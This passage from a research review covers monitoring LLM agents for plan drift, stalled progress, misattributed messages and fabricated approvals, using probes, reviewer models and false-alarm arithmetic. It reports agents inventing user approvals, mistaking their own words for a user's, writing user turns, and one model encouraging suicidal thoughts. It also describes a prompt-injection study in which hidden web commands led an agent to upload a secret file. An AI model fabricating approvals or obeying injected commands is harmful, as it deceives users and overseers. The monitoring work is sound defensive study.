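Promises need a different check from claims, because an agent may break a promise days later without claiming anything. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can drift from a plan. In commitment drift, the plan is missing from later contexts and the agent abandons it, as when a shop agent forgets to send a promised refund. In binding drift, the agent still has the goal but attaches it to the wrong object, as when the shop agent sends the refund to the wrong customer.

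Arjmandi built an agent for puzzle games in which ordinary code keeps the record. The model can propose goals and claims, but the code accepts a claim only if a prediction logged before the action matched what happened. A statement by the model that it has finished does not count as an event in the log. Another part of the code stores the plan and presents it at each step. To measure drift, the code also works out which plan the complete system would have followed, even when the agent can't use that plan.

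With the stored plan, the agent's abandonment score was 0.00. Without it, the score rose to 1.00, so the agent departed from the reference plan at essentially every step where the code could compare the two. Binding errors were 0.00 in both conditions.

The contrast is weaker than it looks because the agent without the store was scored against a plan it was never given. Binding errors could hardly occur either, since the code decided which object each action affected. The main comparison used one game and three runs per condition, and one of the runs without the store produced no abandonment score. None of the project's 52 runs completed a level. The work shows how to log the two kinds of drift separately, but not how reliably such a log would detect either in a real job.

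A monitor can also report drift that did not happen. In one run of Arjmandi's system, an early bug assigned clicks to the wrong object 96 times, and the log wrongly recorded drift. The system discards any run in which more than a quarter of the model's submissions to any one part of the system are malformed, or in which the model stops echoing test entries planted in its input. These and similar rules invalidated four of the first eight runs, each time because of a real defect.

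For the shop, the harness could store "delivery to this customer on Monday" and compare it with every later message to the same customer. This would catch the agent on Tuesday, when it denies taking the order. The check would fail if the harness didn't identify the original sentence as a promise, or if the customer had since agreed to another date by phone.

### Repetition and stalled progress

A confused agent often gets stuck, as o3-mini did in Vending-Bench. Counting repeated actions is an unreliable way to detect this. Luo and colleagues point out that repeated calls may collect useful information, and that an agent can try many different actions without getting closer to its goal.

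Their system, which keeps a structured description of the current situation, therefore looks for a lack of progress. The component that checks each change to this description, called the Belief Sentinel, also judges whether each step made progress in tasks that require the agent to act. The system then computes a health score over the last eight steps:

H = 1 − P × max(S, R)

P is the share of requirements open at the start of the window that stayed open throughout. S is the share of steps without progress, and R measures how often the relevant part of the description returned to an earlier state. The system calculates P separately for things to find out and things to do, and uses the higher value. It raises an alarm when H is 0.25 or less.

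Suppose the shop agent's only open requirement is to find the missing sparkling water, and it stays open for all eight steps, so P is 1. If six of the steps make no progress, S is 0.75. If R is no higher, H is 0.25 and the alarm goes off. If every step had made progress and the description had never returned to an earlier state, H would be 1, even though the water would still be missing.

Both parts of the system improved results. With Qwen3.7-Plus, the agent completed 88.8% of the household tasks in ALFWorld. Success fell to 73.9% without the check on changes, and to 73.1% without stall detection and the recovery steps that follow an alarm. With GLM-5.3, a stronger model, the same removals lowered success by only 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points. In a test of diagnosing computer faults, the full system used about five times as many tokens as an agent that simply reread its history.

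Luo and colleagues report task success but do not report how many alarms were correct. In the fault-diagnosis test, the system detected stalled progress in 74% of Kimi-K3's runs and 53% of GLM-5.3's, yet Kimi-K3 was slightly more accurate. False alarms or successful recovery steps could explain this.

This monitoring is too slow to catch a single invented approval, because it needs eight steps before it can raise an alarm. It may also miss an agent that reaches a false conclusion quickly. If the shop agent decides that somebody stole the water and records the question as settled, the requirement is no longer open. The check on changes might catch this, but in these experiments it ran on the same model as the agent and could have missed the same errors.

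The number of blocked actions is a cruder signal, but tracking it takes almost no computation. Claude Code counts how often its reviewer blocks an action and stops the agent after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. It then asks the user what to do, or ends the process if the session is unattended.

### Questions to a separate copy

An operator can also question a temporary copy of the agent, as Ding and colleagues did in their experiments. Before a risky action, or at regular intervals, the harness sends the copy a question such as "Who gave this instruction?" or "Who will read this?" and records the answer. The exchange stays out of the working agent's context because even a short exchange can change later behavior, as the role reminder did in those experiments.

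The harness should request evidence that it can check. In nathell's case, it could prompt the copy to quote the message that approved the commit, then search for those words in the user's logged messages. The quotation that Claude Fable 5.1 made up would have failed this test. For audience confusion, the harness can compare the recipients the copy names with the actual recipients. Claudius might have named Sarah, who was not on any staff list. Asking the copy how confident it is would add little, because models' confidence in such answers did not predict their accuracy.

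Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Agent Identity Evals*, developed a set of measures based on questions to an agent:

- Identifiability is the share of fresh copies of an agent that give the expected name or role.
- Continuity is the share of earlier facts that the agent recalls correctly, such as an ID number it received three steps before.
- Consistency is the share of pairs of answers to reworded questions that agree.
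- Persistence measures how similar the agent's account of its identity and goals remains from one session to the next.
- Recovery measures how far corrections bring a disturbed agent back to its original answer. If a misleading prompt moves the answer a distance of 0.4 from the original, and corrections reduce this to 0.1, recovery is 0.75.

Perrier and Bennett tried the measures on agents running on GPT-4o-mini. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments, but this probably reflects the strict matching rule more than a complete loss of identity, and they suggest relaxing the rule. An alarm based on this measure would have gone off in every experiment, including those where the agent still planned well. Every score in the main results is exactly 0 or 1, which suggests that each rested on very few questions. The model is also old, and the experiments didn't test whether the agents could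 tell who had written an instruction.

Side questions have three further weaknesses. A copy may answer correctly while the working agent acts on a different assumption, as Qwen3.8-27B did in the guessing game. If the harness has mislabeled a message as the user's, the copy will name the user as its source, so reviewers have to compare the answer with the log. And if the questions come every 20 steps, an agent can act on a false belief for up to 20 steps before anyone asks.

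### A second model that reads the transcript

A model that reads transcripts can look for confusions that nobody anticipated. *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to have hidden behaviors, used one to scan 11,060 transcripts for unplanned behavior. The only reproducible finding was that some models failed to stop at the end of their turn and wrote a user's reply, often a reaction to their own message. The paper traced this to training data in which some of the preferred answers contained a real user turn. After the data was corrected, the scanning model's remaining flags were all false alarms.

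This is also one proven way a model can learn to write the user's lines. A commenter on Young's post had suspected something similar in Claude, but there is no evidence that the same fault caused Claude's false messages.

Subtler errors are harder to find. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted unsupported premises, wrong tool arguments, misread results and other errors in real agent transcripts. An invented approval would count as an unsupported premise. Fourteen models then judged whether a transcript contained an error. Half did, so guessing would score 50%. The best accuracy was 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese.

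Readers do much better when they are asked a narrow question and given the evidence. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reviewer approves an action only when somebody has authorized it. Each scenario kept the action the same and changed the evidence. For example, a refund might be allowed while a permission was active and forbidden after it was withdrawn. Two of eight reviewers judged all 160 test cases correctly. On 1,215 requests from public examples of access-control systems, Qwen3.5-27B wrongly approved one and wrongly denied ten.

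When Jing and colleagues also required approval from a second reviewer model, GPT-OSS Safeguard, the one wrong approval disappeared, but Safeguard blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen had approved. In another test, the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had to list its evidence in a fixed format and gave no usable decision in 117 to 124 of the 160 cases. Each failure blocked the action, so anyone who counted only blocked actions would have mistaken these failures for deliberate refusals.

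An automated reader can still be more reliable than a tired person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while Claude Code's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the reviewer's rate stayed level. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. The commands were also obviously dangerous, whereas an agent that invents an approval may then do something that looks routine.

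## Warning signs inside the model and how far an alarm can be trusted

An operator who runs an open model can also read its activations before the harness carries out an action. The best-supported warning sign is a mismatch between a message's label and the role the model perceives, because this mismatch has predicted what models do next. Movement away from the assigned character and rising uncertainty correlate with bad outcomes, but often too weakly to be very useful, or they appear too late. Alarms based on a weakened self-index or on falling attention to instructions are only proposals.

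### A message that reads as someone else's

Suppose the shop agent writes "yes, cut the prices" in its own turn. The text is labeled assistant, but a role probe might score it as 80% user-like. The harness could then hold any tool call that follows. Ye and colleagues leave open whether such a mismatch could expose an attack before the model responds, and they don't discuss text that an agent invents itself.

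Their experiments on attacks do show that the probe reading is informative. They hid a command to upload a secret file in web pages that an agent had to summarize, and varied the wording around it with 212 templates. Some templates stated that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group with the least user-like readings and 70% of the time in the group with the most user-like readings. These readings were available before the model produced any output. The perceived role also seems to cause the behavior. When Ye and colleagues removed the reasoning style from a related attack that used forged reasoning, but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

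A mismatch alarm would miss cases where the harness has stored the agent's sentence under a user label, because the label and the perceived role would match. It would also go off needlessly when an agent drafts an email for its owner or quotes a customer. The warning might come very late too, since a model can write a false approval and the tool call that relies on it in one output. The harness can still stop the call if it waits for the alarm's reading before running it.

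A monitor could instead measure the self-index on the agent's own messages and warn when it weakens. The edits by Li and colleagues are good evidence that some models use the self-index. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, it had its effect mainly at the tokens that close a message, before the last third of the layers, which suggests measuring it there. But nobody has shown that it weakens during a long job, or that it weakens before an agent misattributes a message. Of the 25 models, 12 had no self-index to monitor.

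### Distance from the assigned character

In 2025 Chen and colleagues (not the Chens cited earlier) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), the traits include sycophancy, harmful intent and a tendency to hallucinate. A monitor computes how far the model's current activations point in each direction. Chen and colleagues used these readings to monitor and steer a model in use, to predict how further training would change its character, and to flag training data likely to change it for the worse. Lu and colleagues used similar methods to find the Assistant Axis.

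None of these traits is quite the same as role or context confusion. The hallucination reading might rise when the shop agent invents a delivery, but an agent that mistakes its own words for the owner's could have normal readings on every trait.

Lu and colleagues give one example in which the axis would have provided a warning. During a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B moved away from the assistant end of the axis and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. Keeping the model's activations within the normal range reduced the problem. We can't tell from one case how often a model moves that far without doing harm.

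Ding and colleagues found an early, lasting shift in agents' behavior during coding sessions. An alarm that compares an agent with its own behavior an hour ago would miss this shift, so comparing the agent with a fresh copy of the same model would be better.

### Fading instructions

Gamage attributes agents' growing disregard for prohibitions to falling attention, so it seems natural to monitor how much attention the model pays to its instructions. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, gives reasons to distrust that number. Xiang gave small models two prompts that differed, for instance, in a single word, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how different the activations still were t tokens later. Beyond the first layers of the trained models, the difference shrank roughly in proportion to

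t^(−α), with α between about 0.55 and 0.7

When the text became ten times as long, only 20% to 28% of the difference remained. Attention weights alone were a poor measure of this loss because attention sinks receive weight without carrying information about the prompt.

An alarm based on the activations themselves might measure little more than how long the agent has been running, because the prompt's trace fades in every long context, even when the agent is working well.

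*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) proposes that a model repeatedly works out its goal from the instructions and its progress so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. Certain attention heads, which the paper calls goal heads, read the task description. When the researchers changed what these heads read partway through a programming task, the model switched to a different part of the task. A monitor could get a more specific signal by checking what the goal heads are reading just before a risky action, though this would be a new use of the method.

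### Predicting failure during real runs

Other researchers have tested monitors on running agents, usually to predict whether the agent will fail its task. Failure is not the same as confusion, but these studies measure lead time, which is how long before the outcome a monitor gives useful warning. They score monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5.

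*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on three small models that crafted items in a text game or shopped in a simulated store. In the game, the probes for two of the models scored 0.86 and 0.81 after a single round. A monitor that used only simple features of the agent's behavior was barely better than chance at that point and became informative around rounds 3 and 4. Results were more uneven in the store, where one model's probe rose from 0.59 in round 1 to 0.90 in round 3 and another became informative only after the first two rounds.

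Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, tested whether probes could predict if a program would pass its tests several steps later. For one of their two models, the probes scored about 0.77 and 0.82 on two sets of tasks when judging the current program. They scored only about 0.55 and 0.65 when predicting 25 steps ahead, so a warning that early is weak.

Some of this apparent ability to predict failure may come from recognizing hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that solved one task in nine of ten attempts and another in only one of ten. A monitor that uses only the identity of the task scores 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it assigns the same risk of failure to every attempt at a task, so it can't predict which attempts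 will fail.

They then took recorded runs from Silva and colleagues' study and compared only attempts at the same task by the same model. Probes that read activations from one of the first ten turns scored about 0.51 on average. The activations did reveal which software project the agent was working on, perfectly in the best case. A weak signal could still exist, since the test for one model could not rule out scores below about 0.55. Ruan and colleagues tested each probe on tasks it had not seen in training, but a probe can detect that an unfamiliar task is hard, so their early scores may also reflect task difficulty.

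If agents misattribute messages more often in long sessions, a probe for source confusion might learn to recognize long sessions instead of the confusion itself. A fair test would compare confused and normal steps within the same session.

Stronger agents may also be harder to monitor. Across 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.66 between how capable a model was and how well its behavior predicted which attempts would fail. For the two strongest models, the monitor did no better than guessing.

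Uncertainty measures have mostly given late warnings. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. They also calculated uncertainty from the models' token probabilities. Halfway through a run, no measure scored above 0.60 on average, but at the last step stated confidence scored 0.85. The agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so doubts about the first were a poor guide to the final answer. In command-line tasks, where actions leave lasting changes, stated confidence already scored 0.66 to 0.78 at the halfway point. A shop agent's orders and emails also leave lasting changes, so its doubts might be similarly informative.

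*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that, in runs of up to 50 steps, agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict errors better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. *TRACER* (2026) notes that token probabilities can remain high while an agent repeats itself or misuses its tools. Confused agents may not be uncertain at all. Claude, for example, had no apparent doubt when it told Dwyer that he had written Claude's own message.

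All these probes were built for open models, and most of the runs were short. Ruan and colleagues' agents had at most 20 rounds, and the web searchers could make at most 80 tool calls. Each probe is also tied to one model's activations, so an operator who switches models has to train a new probe on labeled examples of a rare failure. Transfer between tasks is more promising. When Silva and colleagues moved their correctness probes from one set of coding tasks to the other, the scores fell by only 0.04 to 0.09. But Ruan and colleagues recalibrated their monitor for each kind of task and did not test it on an unfamiliar one.

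For closed models such as Claude or GPT, *Nautilus Compass* proposes comparing each prompt with reference texts that users can write themselves. The paper lists "fabricating prior agreement" among the ways deployed agents drift, which is close to inventing a user's approval.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Suppose that an agent is confused at 1 step in 1,000, and that a detector catches 90% of confused steps but also flags 1% of normal ones. Of 100,000 steps, 100 are confused and 99,900 are normal. The detector raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve is real. The share of alarms that are true is

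p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the rate of confusion, d is the share of confused steps that the detector catches, and f is the share of normal steps that it flags. Because p is so small, lowering f matters most. A detector that caught every confused step would add 10 true alarms, while one with half the false-alarm rate would remove about 500 false ones.

Now suppose that a second check of equal quality examines every flagged step. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 81 true alarms and about 10 false ones remain. But two probes on the same model might both react to the same harmless email draft. If the two checks' results have a correlation of r on normal steps, both flag a normal step with probability

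f² + r·f·(1 − f)

The table applies the same correlation to confused steps.

| Correlation between the checks | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 83 | 208 | 29% |
| 1 (always agree) | 90 | 999 | 8% |

If the false alarms of two checks have even a modest correlation of 0.2, combining the checks leaves about twenty times as many false alarms as it would if they were independent. A probe should therefore be paired with a different kind of check, such as searching the harness's log for the supposed approval.

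False alarms also add up during a run. At 1% per step, a run of 100 normal steps has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. Ruan and colleagues therefore set a limit on false alarms for the whole run. Their monitor can stop an agent at any of six rounds, and they tuned it so that a chosen share of the runs that would otherwise succeed, such as 90%, passes all six checks. An operator whose only shop agent has been running for three weeks doesn't have enough runs to confirm that at least 99% pass. Confirming that with 95% confidence takes about 299 successful test runs with no false stops.

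Measured false-alarm rates can be lower than the hypothetical 1% per step. *AgentForesight* (2026) describes a small model that reads transcripts while a team of agents works. It raised a false alarm in 4 of 169 sound runs (2.4%), though with so few cases the true rate could be from about 1% to 6%. In one of the four, an agent checking a math answer marked the answer wrong, then corrected itself at the next step.

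### Checking irreversible actions first

Nobody will examine 1,089 alarms carefully. But suppose only 500 of the 100,000 steps do something the agent can't undo, such as paying a supplier or emailing a customer, and a person checks only the alarms at those steps. If confusion is as common at these steps as at the others, the detector raises five or six alarms there, nearly all of them false. These alarms are no more reliable than the rest, but a person has time to investigate each one.

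Whether a step is worth checking also depends on how much a mistake would cost. A flagged step has about an 8% chance of being confused, so a reliable check is worthwhile if the mistake would cost more than about 12 times as much as the check. Among the 98,911 unflagged steps, 10 are confused, or about 1 in 9,900. If a check costs $1 and a wrong payment would cost $20,000, the expected loss at an unflagged payment is about $2, so the check is still worthwhile. The most damaging actions should therefore always require a check. The detector is more useful for the many actions that would be annoying but possible to reverse.

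Stopping a whole run to save computation requires a much better monitor. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated monitors of different accuracy on recorded coding runs with a fixed budget. Stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only when the monitor scored at least about 0.84 to 0.93 on attempts at the same task, depending on the budget. The real early monitors scored 0.50 to 0.55. These thresholds are for saving computation, so they don't apply to a step that would delete someone's inbox.

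### What to do when an alarm goes off

The mildest response to an alarm is to hold the flagged action while the harness checks it. If the alarm is false, the operator loses only a little time. Interrupting the agent's work can do more harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a monitor that predicted failure well in tests made agents less successful, because it disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

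A harness can also remind the agent of its instructions. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends sending reminders as user messages, because agents followed these more often than system messages. This is a risky remedy for source confusion because it puts text no user wrote under the user label.

In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, repeating a fixed reminder when a monitor triggered it worked no better than repeating it on a regular schedule. Reminders that addressed the specific lapse reduced drift the most, although some drift continued in every condition. An alarm that identifies the suspicious message is therefore more useful than one that only reports a high score.

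If the context already contains a false message, the harness can restart the agent with a clean context. It should rebuild that context from its log, with the original instructions, the user's real messages and a list of completed actions. Without that list, a restarted shop agent might order the sparkling water again. The harness shouldn't use a summary written by the confused agent, because the summary may repeat the false message as fact.

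Some evidence suggests that restarting an agent works better than asking it to reconsider. In the web-search study, Li and colleagues compared two responses to low confidence. One made the agent pause and reflect as soon as its stated confidence fell below 80%. The other let it finish, then restarted it if its final confidence was below 90%, with a note that its earlier answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more accurate answers with both models and on all three question sets. But restarting can be unsafe when a task includes actions such as payments, which, unlike web searches, an agent can't safely repeat.

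Before an irreversible action, the harness should ask a person for approval, showing them the proposed action and the original message that supposedly authorized it. It should leave out the agent's explanation, which may repeat the mistake. If nobody answers, the action can stay on hold while the agent does other work. Pausing an agent that monitors training runs would also stop the monitoring, so the harness should instead block the proposed change and keep the old monitoring rules running until someone replies.
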